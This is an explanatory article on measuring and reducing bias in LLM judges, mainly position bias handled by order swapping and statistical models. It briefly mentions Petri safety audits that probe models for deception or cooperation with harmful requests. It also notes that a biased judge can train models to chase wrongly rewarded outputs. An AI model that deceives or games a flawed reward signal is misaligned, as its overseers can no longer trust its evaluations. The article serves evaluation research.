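# Reducing bias in LLM judges through the judging protocol: answer order, references, rubrics and reasoning

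## What an LLM judge does and how its bias is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades or compares other models' answers. Developers use LLM judges because many questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but not whether a travel blog post is engaging or an explanation is clear. People can judge these qualities, but that takes time and money, so a judge model does it instead. However, the model's verdicts also shift with things unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first. A consistent shift in one direction is called a bias.

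Some remedies involve training a new judge or correcting an existing judge's scores afterwards. Cheaper remedies keep the same model and change the judging protocol, meaning everything about how one prompts the judge and combines its outputs.

### What goes in and what comes out

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe judging as a function with four inputs: the text to evaluate, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer that serves as a standard of comparison. The function can return a result (a score, a ranking or a label), an explanation of that result, and feedback on how to improve the text. In the simplest case all the inputs go into one prompt, which could look like this:

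> Read the question and the two answers below. Which answer helps the person more? Consider accuracy and clarity, and pay no attention to the order or length of the answers. Give your reasons in two sentences. Then write A, B or TIE on the last line.
>
> Question: Why do leaves turn red in autumn?
>
> Answer A: (text of the first answer)
>
> Answer B: (text of the second answer)

A program then reads the last line and records the verdict. This is pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging requires many more judgments as models are added, since ten models produce 45 pairs per question but only ten answers to score.

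Both public rankings of AI models and companies' own tests depend on verdicts from LLM judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test in which an LLM grades free-form answers about long PDF documents against a rubric, and another that combines code tests with an LLM judge. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), a leaderboard from Mercor, replaced its panel of judge models with a single one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any bias in that model can now affect every score.

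Safety evaluations also use LLM judges. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios that might lead the model under test to deceive or to cooperate with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Inspect Petri*, a version Meridian Labs made with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes more than 170 starting scenarios, and its judge applies the same rubric to all of them.

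Judges also supply training data. *FairJudge* (2026) names preference-based alignment as a main use of judges alongside evaluation. In preference-based alignment, a model learns from verdicts about which answers are better. Besides distorting rankings, a biased judge can therefore train the model to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### The biases and their discovery

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had already tried it in a blog post, as had others, but this paper was the first to compare LLM verdicts systematically with human votes. It also described three biases that researchers have studied ever since.

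Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

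A few weeks earlier, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had shown how badly this could distort a ranking. They used ChatGPT to compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 66 when it came second, even though the prompt told the judge not to let the order matter. Position matters most in close pairs, where the two answers are nearly equal in quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order changed 37 of 80 results for Vicuna against ChatGPT, but only 4 of 80 for Vicuna against the clearly weaker Alpaca-13B.

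Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 still rated the longer answer better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Judges can also be biased towards short answers.

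Style bias is a preference for a format, such as markdown headings and bullet points, when the content is the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, checked whether judges might prefer markdown simply because it is easier to read. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but those four models chose markdown much more often than the humans did.

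Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to establish because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but they could not tell whether this was bias. Later work adds a baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts only how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The size of the effect is still disputed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate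 that roughly 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests a longer list of nine biases, including those caused by an invented citation and by a sentence claiming that 90% of people favour one of the answers.

### Two benchmarks: MT-Bench and LLMBar

To test whether a protocol helps, researchers need pairs of answers with a known verdict. Two collections of such pairs are common in the literature, and they define a good verdict differently.

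MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 questions in eight categories, from writing and role play to mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. LLM judges are thus compared with human preferences, which differ from person to person. Two human voters agreed in 63% of cases with ties included and in 81% without them. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 66% of cases with ties and 85% without, and the 85% figure is a large part of why LLM judges became popular.

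LLMBar, from Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tests whether a judge can tell an answer that follows its instruction from one that does not. It has 419 pairs. The 100 "natural" ones come from existing preference data, which Zeng and colleagues filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the "adversarial" ones, the worse answer is superficially attractive. (Later papers sometimes describe all 419 as adversarial.)

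To build the largest adversarial group in LLMBar, 134 pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and looked for a second one that was related but clearly different. A weak model answered the original instruction. The competing answer came from a stronger source, often a stronger model, and responded to the second instruction, so it tended to read better while missing the request. Four judges built on ChatGPT then voted on each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers removed any pair that most of the eight votes got right. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels. Judges built on ChatGPT score below chance on the adversarial pairs, partly because the filtering removed pairs that such judges mostly got right.

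A protocol can do well on MT-Bench and poorly on LLMBar. If voters like long, tidy answers, a judge that also prefers them will agree with the voters on MT-Bench, but it will be marked wrong on LLMBar whenever it picks a tidy answer that ignores the instruction.

### Measuring agreement and bias

Four measures carry most of the evidence. A made-up example shows how they relate. A judge compares 100 pairs and calls no ties, and people have labelled the same pairs:

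| | Humans chose the first answer | Humans chose the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the first answer | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Judge chose the second answer | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Human agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human label:

agreement = matching verdicts / all verdicts = (55 + 15) / 100 = 0.70

Some of these matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

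κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

To get c, one multiplies the judge's share of each verdict by the humans' share and adds the products. The judge chose the first answer 80% of the time and the humans did so 60% of the time, so c = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.44, about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 with the usual prompt matched their human majority label in 52.7% of cases, for a kappa of 0.24, while their individual annotators averaged 71.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

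The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is exchanged:

flip rate = pairs with a different winner / all pairs

Suppose the judge sees the 100 pairs again with the answers swapped and picks a different winner in 40 of them. The flip rate is 0.40. Measuring it requires no human labels, but the rate reflects randomness as well as bias, because a model may also change its verdict when given the identical prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated. If repetition changed 5 of the 100 verdicts, the excess would be 0.35.

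The signed bias score adds a direction. In the form that Soumik uses, it is

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers non-target)

where the target is whatever the bias would favour: the first answer, the longer one, the markdown version, or the one from the judge's own model family. The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. In the example, let all 40 changed pairs go to whichever answer came first. Over both rounds the first answer then wins 140 of 200 verdicts, and b = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Had half of the 40 pairs gone to the first answer both times and half to the second, b would be 0 with the flip rate still at 0.40. Such a judge is unstable without leaning to either side.

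A signed score depends on the answer pairs used to calculate it. Soumik uses pairs that deserve a tie, which for position bias means two identical answers. This is an easy test, because Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always called a tie on identical answers but often reversed themselves on answers that were only similar.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer has a flip rate of zero and gives the same verdict every time, but it is wrong whenever the longer answer is worse. Real judges can be nearly as consistent and still be wrong. On the 134 LLMBar pairs described above, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 reason about each pair in both orders and reconcile any contradiction. The final verdicts agreed across orders in 99.3% of cases and were correct in 78.7%, so GPT-4 misjudged about a fifth of the pairs whichever answer came first.

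*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models from nine providers, run on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off where possible, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

Two of the judges combined near-perfect repeatability with strong position bias. Norman and colleagues measured repeat reliability on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988. These high scores are expected because all runs used temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The same two judges had the worst position bias of all 21, at 0.192 and 0.125, where position bias is defined as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one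 half. On MT-Bench, Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The exact size of its bias is less certain. Under the stated definition, the first answer's win rate cannot exceed one half by more than half this flip rate, so ties or a different way of counting must have affected the 0.192.

Norman and colleagues also found that agreement with humans on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower when they replaced the raw match rate with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, fell from 0.849 to 0.511. They attribute the drop to chance, but with three equally likely verdicts, correcting 0.85 for chance only lowers it to about 0.78. The rest seems to come from ties, which are hard to match. The raw match rate leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. Older figures from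 Zheng and colleagues allow a rough split. GPT-4's agreement fell from 85% to 66% once ties counted, and correcting 66% for a one-in-three chance of matching gives 0.49, close to what Norman and colleagues report. Ties and chance thus each account for roughly half of the drop, and an 85% match rate on MT-Bench considerably overstates how well a judge agrees with humans.

The choice of measure matters just as much for bias. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.001 between the difference in length and the verdict, which suggests practically no verbosity bias. Soumik reports a signed score of +0.44 for the same model on pairs in which one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Natural pairs, such as those in MT-Bench, differ in many ways besides length, so a modest bias towards longer answers can go undetected. The expanded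 pairs isolate the effect of length.

Whether a protocol change is worth adopting therefore depends on two things. The first is whether it also helps with other models and data. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets. If the ranking of judges depends this much on the data, an improvement with one model on one benchmark is weak evidence that the change will help elsewhere.

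A change that reduces one bias may also affect others. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of cases in which it gave the same verdict in both answer orders rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because the longer prompts cost four times as much, and partly because they could not tell whether the examples had made the verdicts more accurate or introduced new biases.

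## Judging each pair in both orders

Order swapping is the most common remedy for position bias. The judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order, and a program combines the two verdicts. The method works with any model and needs no training or human labels, but it doubles the number of judge calls. Its value also depends on what the program does when the two verdicts conflict.

### The procedure

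Take two answers, X and Y, to the same question.

1. Call the judge with X as Answer A and Y as Answer B.
2. Call it again in a fresh conversation with Y as Answer A and X as Answer B, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Translate both verdicts from places into answers. "A" means X in the first call and Y in the second. A tie stays a tie.
4. Combine the two translated verdicts into one.

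If a program skips step 3, it counts a judge that prefers X in both orders as inconsistent, because the judge returns "A" and then "B". It also counts a judge that always picks the first answer as consistent, because that judge returns "A" both times.

Step 4 is simple when both calls favour the same answer. Practice varies when one call favours X and the other is a tie. Soumik keeps a verdict only if both calls match, so a win and a tie count as a tie. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, count this as a win for X. A conflict, where X wins one call and Y wins the other, is harder to handle.

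### Four ways to combine the verdicts

Zheng and colleagues proposed two rules. They used the tie-on-disagreement rule, which they call conservative. Under this rule, an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The other rule, which they call aggressive, is to judge each pair once, in random order. They expect this to work when there are many pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a short code example of the random rule, in which the program draws a random number, orders the answers accordingly and maps the verdict back to the original answers.

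The other two rules use the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, including "A" and "B" when it states its verdict. One rule averages X's probability of winning over the two orders. The other averages the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half.

A simple model shows how the rules differ. Let d be the judge's preference for X over Y on their content, and let b be a constant bonus for whichever answer comes first, both in log-odds. Then X's log-odds of winning are

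X first: d + b

X second: d − b

The mean of the two is d, so the bonus cancels. Half their difference is b, so the same two calls also measure the bias.

Suppose d = 0.5 and b = 1. X's log-odds are 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.818 and 0.378. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, or a probability of 0.622, which is what an unbiased judge would produce. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.598, so X still wins, but by a smaller margin.

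| Rule | Calls per pair | Needs probabilities | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | 2 | yes | X wins, 0.622 |
| Average the probabilities | 2 | yes | X wins, 0.598 |
| Tie on disagreement | 2 | no | tie |
| One random order | 1 | no | X or Y, depending on the draw |

The last two rows assume a judge that always returns its more likely verdict, as a model does at temperature 0. Such a judge picks X in the first call and Y in the second, so the tie-on-disagreement rule records a tie and loses the correct preference for X. The same happens to every pair in which b is larger than d, whichever answer is better. The rule therefore turns close pairs into ties, and it does so over a wider range of pairs when the judge is more biased.

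The two averages always agree on the winner. The mean probability exceeds one half when X's probability in one order is greater than Y's probability in the other, and that is also when the log-odds add up to more than zero. They differ only in the strength of the preference. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give the exact relation:

mean probability − ½ = (unbiased probability − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

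where t = tanh(b/2) and u = tanh(d/2). In the example the factor is 0.80. If b were 3, it would be 0.19, and the mean probability would be only 0.523.

This matters mostly for rankings. Many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which scores competitors so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of one beating the other. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged probabilities generally cannot fit this model exactly if the judge has a position bias. The error is usually small, because for closely matched competitors averaging in effect rescales the score differences, shrinking them by about 21% when b = 1. The order of the competitors stays the same, but two judges with different biases will produce gaps of different sizes.

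If the judge's verdicts are random draws from its probabilities, conflicts also arise by chance. In the example, both calls favour X with probability 0.309, both favour Y with probability 0.114, and they conflict with probability 0.578. An unbiased judge with the same d would still give conflicting verdicts 47% of the time. When the calls agree, the bias does not affect which answer they favour, because the odds that they agree on X rather than Y are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d), which does not contain b.

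### What a conflicting pair still reveals

In the example, the judge preferred X more strongly in one order than it preferred Y in the other, and the tie-on-disagreement rule discards that difference. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much accuracy is lost by discarding it. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, judge RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judge could also call a tie, which earned half credit. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities across both orders and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%. Both methods give the same verdict when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs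 where the orders disagreed.

The gain is much smaller for a stronger judge. GPT-4o, choosing between two options with no tie, went from 88.4% to 88.6% on RewardBench and from 86.3% to 87.3% on MT-Bench. It contradicts itself less often when the order is swapped, so averaging has less to correct. Averaging lowered the score of one judge, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging. Its score on MT-Bench fell from 43.0% to 33.4% when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. Averaging can hurt in this way because it brings out the judge's underlying preference, which can be wrong.

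Forcing a winner on every pair can also increase error. On RewardBench, averaging the probabilities before picking a winner raised Llama's mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more squared error than a tie. Keeping the averaged probability instead of converting it into a winner lowered the error to between 0.21 and 0.22, with an accuracy of about 73%. If the verdicts feed into a further calculation, it is better to store the probability.

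Scores can stand in for probabilities when a provider does not reveal them. In balanced position calibration, the method of Wang and colleagues (2023), the judge sees both answers in one prompt and scores each from 1 to 10. It does this k times in each order, and the final score of an answer R is

score(R) = (sum of R's k scores in first place + sum of R's k scores in second place) / 2k

Suppose a judge gives answer X a 9 and answer Y a 6 when X comes first, but gives X a 7 and Y an 8 when Y comes first. Each order has a different winner, but X averages 8 and Y averages 7, so X wins.

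Graded verdicts work in a similar way. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes five possible verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Let v₁ be the verdict with the candidate answer in place A and v₂ the verdict with the places exchanged. Then

preference for the candidate = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for place A = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

A DeepSeek model compared each of 500 candidates with a fixed rival answer. The estimates averaged −0.52 for the candidate and −0.33 for place A, so the rival led by 0.85 of a step in place B but by only 0.19 in place A. The calculation treats all steps as equally large, and it is inaccurate at the ends of the scale. If the candidate deserves +2 and place A adds another 1, the first verdict should be +3 but is capped at +2. The formulas then give 1.5 for the candidate and 0.5 for place A, instead of 2 and 1.

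### Where swapping fails

The cancellation requires the bonus for first place to be the same for both answers. Let it be b₁ when X comes first and b₂ when Y does. X's log-odds are then d + b₁ and d − b₂, and their mean is

d + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

This could happen if, for instance, a long answer gains more from coming first than a short one. If d = −0.2 (Y is slightly better), b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.4, the mean is +0.1 and X wins. We can't detect the error from the two calls, because they give only two numbers and there are three unknowns: d, b₁ and b₂.

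A larger problem is any bias that travels with the answer. If the judge likes length, a long answer benefits in either place. The d that swapping recovers is really

d = quality difference + c × length difference

where c is the strength of the judge's liking for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the two terms if each answer has its own unknown quality. Raising c and lowering the quality of the long answers to match leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. They fitted such a model to 48 sets of real verdicts, and in each set every value of c fitted equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The position term has no such problem, because the order can change while the answers stay the same. To measure c one has to vary the length while the content stays the same, and when Xu and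 colleagues had the judge compare short and long versions of the same content, the data did determine c.

Soumik's measurements fit this account. Order swapping changed the signed score for style bias by at most 0.06, while four of his five judges had scores of 0.40 or more before swapping. Verbosity bias changed by up to 0.16, with no consistent improvement across models.

### How the scoring of ties changes the result

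How the researcher scores ties can affect whether order swapping appears to help or hurt. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, each with one correct winner. A judge picks the right answer in both orders on 70 pairs, the wrong answer in both orders on 10, and a different answer in each order on the other 20.

With one random order per pair, it gets the 70 right and, on average, half of the 20, for an accuracy of 80%. With both orders and the tie-on-disagreement rule, the 20 pairs become ties. If a tie counts as an error, accuracy is 70%. If a tie earns half credit, it is 80% again. In general, with r for the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders and f for the flip rate:

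one random order: r + f/2

both orders, tie counts as an error: r

both orders, tie earns half credit: r + f/2

Counting ties as errors thus makes swapping look worse by half the flip rate, even with the same verdicts, because the single-order score includes lucky guesses that the swapped score leaves out. If ties get half credit, swapping doesn't change the expected accuracy, but it does identify the 20 pairs on which the judge is unreliable. On the other 80, the judge in the example is right 87.5% of the time.

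Soumik counts a tie as an error whenever the benchmark has a labelled winner. Every pair in LLMBar has one, and order swapping lowered the scores of all five judges there. On MT-Bench, where people can also call ties, a tie can be the right verdict, and swapping raised agreement for all five judges by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The opposite results are at least partly due to the scoring. JudgeBench also counts conflicting verdicts as errors, on the grounds that a judge that contradicts itself is guessing or cannot tell the answers apart. This is a sensible test of whether a judge is dependable, but the score should not be compared with one from a single order.

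The number of ties also depends on the rest of the prompt. Under the tie-on-disagreement rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 32.8% with a plain prompt. The rate fell to 12.5% with a prompt that asked for reasoning and rubric scores, because the model's verdicts in the two orders agreed more often.

Conflicting verdicts can also help identify which pairs are worth paying humans to review. Wang and colleagues (2023) collected six verdicts per pair, three in each order, and sent the 20% of pairs with the most mixed verdicts to human annotators. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Part of this rise was automatic, because the annotators' majority vote was also the reference label, so all 16 reviewed pairs counted as correct. But the size of the rise implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about nine of those 16 pairs, or 56%, compared with 37.5%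 of all pairs.

### A second order or more pairs

Judging 200 pairs once each, with the answers in random order, takes as many judgments as judging 100 pairs in both orders. The 200 pairs usually give a better estimate of how often one model beats another.

Both methods have the same expected result when conflicts count as half a win, so the choice comes down to random error. Let m be the win rate and f the flip rate, and assume that the judge gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt. Comparing the variances of the two estimates shows that both orders are more precise only if

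f > 2m(1 − m)

For two evenly matched models, the win rate m is one half, and the judge would have to contradict itself on more than half of all pairs before judging both orders gave a smaller standard error than random order for the same number of calls. Suppose instead that model X wins in both orders on 70% of questions, loses in both on 10%, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 20%. The win rate is then 80% and the threshold falls to 32%. Since 20% is below that threshold, random order is more precise. With 200 calls, its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for both orders.

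This calculation assumes that further questions and answers cost nothing. A fixed benchmark has no further questions, so the alternative to judging each pair in a second order is to repeat the judgment in the same order. Wang and colleagues (2023) compared these options at equal cost on 80 questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority in 62.5% of cases when sampled three times in each order, and in 60.9% when sampled six times in one randomly chosen order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. Both differences favour using the second order, as expected, because repeating a prompt averages out randomness but not position bias. But they amount to only one to three questions out of 80.

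Random order is also a poor choice when individual verdicts matter, for example when a verdict decides which of two answers a model will learn from. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to pick the best of several candidate solutions, therefore judges every pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, it chooses the winner at random. On average, this gives each solution half credit, and it lets the tournament continue.

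### Estimating the bias with a statistical model

If a judge's position bias is roughly the same on every pair, one can estimate it once from all the verdicts together. Two methods published in autumn 2026 do this.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) starts from pairs judged in both orders. It gives each pair a preference θ and a tendency to produce ties, and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds of X beating Y are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other, so 2θ and 2β correspond to d and b above. The model does not need the judge's probabilities. For any proposed values of θ and β, it calculates how likely the observed verdict was in each order and multiplies the two to get the paired-swap likelihood. A single pair provides little evidence about β, but all of a judge's pairs share the same β, so the evidence accumulates.

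Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 simulated comparisons. The estimate of β settled at 0.01 for a judge without position bias and at 1.40 for one built to favour the first answer. When each pair appeared in only one order, the estimate stayed far from the correct value, because the model has a separate θ for every pair and the effects of preference and position can't be separated from a single order.

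However, knowing the bias doesn't help decide a pair whose two verdicts conflict. If the answer shown first won both times, the paired-swap likelihood is the same for d = 0.5 as for d = −0.5, so the verdicts contain no information about which answer is better, whatever the size of b. Deciding such a pair requires other evidence, and BayesJudge uses human labels and other judges.

The method also depends on letting people call ties. If they must choose and 60% pick X, their preferences could be split 60–40 with no ties, or 30% could prefer X, 20% Y and 50% see no difference. The forced choices would look the same in both cases. The results of Wang, Zhang and Choi are in some tension with this, since Llama was most accurate without a tie option, at 74.2% on RewardBench against 73.2% with one. However, every pair in their benchmark has a winner, so a tie is never the right answer.

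A judge can still disagree with people after position bias is accounted for. On SummEval, a collection of rated text summaries, BayesJudge combined human labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and predicted the labels of held-out experts with 65.3% accuracy. Its accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' labels was only 42.3%, compared with 68.9% for a version without the LLM judge. The judge's preferences were evidently closer to the experts' than to the crowdworkers'.

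DIAL, from September, ranks models instead of deciding single pairs. Cai and colleagues give each competing model one score per judge, and the log-odds of a win are the difference between two scores plus or minus the judge's position bias. Because each model takes part in many comparisons, DIAL can estimate the bias even if no pair ever appears in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X. Adding the log-odds of the first-placed model winning gives

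(X − Y + b) + (Y − Z + b) + (Z − X + b) = 3b

where X, Y and Z now stand for the models' scores. The scores cancel and the bias remains. Cai and colleagues prove that one such loop of comparisons is enough, provided the biases around it do not cancel. A common benchmark design fails this test. If every model faces only a fixed baseline, and the baseline always comes first, there are no loops, and the bias is indistinguishable from a stronger baseline. Showing some of those pairs in both orders solves the problem.

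Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences, including MT-Bench. In one test, they used five judges with a strong position bias and swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons. A model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL stayed stable. DIAL also stayed stable when they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. It is therefore most useful for existing verdicts where most comparisons used the same order. Anyone collecting new verdicts can avoid most of the problem by randomising the order. Like the simple averages, DIAL assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair.

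### Lists of more than two answers

A judge can also rank a whole list of answers in one call. Two answers have two possible orders, three have six, and seven have 5,040, so trying every order soon becomes impractical. With seven answers, moving the first answer to the end after each call puts every answer in every position over seven calls. But each answer mostly keeps the same neighbours, so any effect of neighbouring answers remains.

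Ranking a list of answers directly can work well. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rank six answers to each MT-Bench question, and its ordering of two answers matched the human preference in 86.8% of cases. That is about as accurate as GPT-4o's pairwise judging in both orders, which takes 30 calls for six answers. Asking the model to write out all the pairwise preferences before the list lowered accuracy to 83.7%. But of the listwise methods they tried, ranking directly showed the most position bias, and writing out the pairwise preferences first showed the least.

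Splitting the list into pairs and judging each pair in both orders keeps position bias measurable, but the verdicts may not form a ranking. A judge can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, whichever order the answers in each pair are shown in. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this inconsistency on sets of six answers by counting how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent order, with ties allowed.

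## How much position bias current judges still show

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, so it matters how often current judges change their verdict when the answers swap places. Published figures for models from 2025 and 2026 range from about 4% to about 90% of pairs. Much of this variation arises because some studies used pairs that were harder to judge than others. The studies also tested different judges and treated randomness differently.

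### Flips beyond chance

The lowest figures come from October 2026, when Lukassen and colleagues reran the tests of CALM, a benchmark Ye and colleagues built to measure twelve biases of LLM judges. For position bias, they used 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer from a public training dataset. The judge wrote a short explanation and then had to pick a winner. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers.

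Each prompt went to the judge twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped. The last column of the table shows the excess, which is the flip rate minus the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

| Judge | Changed after swapping (%) | Changed on repetition (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 |
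| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The first two judges, from the original CALM study, tended to favor the first answer. The five models from 2026 show little preference for either position.

Even a judge without position bias can have a high flip rate, meaning that its verdict often changes when the answers are swapped. If order has no effect, the judge picks answer X with the same probability a in both orders, and its verdict changes with probability 2a(1 − a). This is 50% for a judge that is guessing. So if every verdict names a winner, randomness alone can produce any flip rate up to 50%, but no higher.

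Subtracting the changes on repetition helps, but it can hide some of the bias. For a single pair, the expected excess is

a(1 − a′) + a′(1 − a) − 2a(1 − a) = (a − a′)(2a − 1)

The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so the excess never overstates how far the order moves the judge. Lukassen and colleagues prove the same bound in a different way. The measure is least sensitive on pairs where the judge is undecided, because the second factor is zero when a = 0.5. If swapping moves such a pair from 0.5 to 0.9, the excess is still zero.

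This matters little for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which changed only 4% to 7% of their verdicts in total. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, which each changed 15%. Their excess of 6 points is a cautious estimate, and the 95% interval reaches 10 points for Qwen and 9 for Haiku.

### Studies that found more flips

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues measured how often eight LLM judges changed their verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while four MiniMax models changed between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the newest, M2.7, at 14.7%. More accurate judges tended to flip less, but they still flipped. The correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.957. The judges ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little room for randomness.

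Flips explain less than a third of the errors made by the weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which was right on 46.3% of pairs. A flipped pair is wrong in only one of the two orders, so if the order was random, it counts as half an error on average. Flips therefore account for 16 of the judge's 54 percentage points of error. The other 38 points come from pairs it got wrong in both orders.

The differences between judges can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues had three models compare pairs of summaries from SummEval in both orders at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on 142 pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 329 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 908. If these counts refer to the same 1,000 pairs as the rest of their SummEval analysis, the rates are 14%, 33% and 91%. The counts include pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other, but on 794 of its 908 inconsistent pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5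 chose the summary shown second both times.

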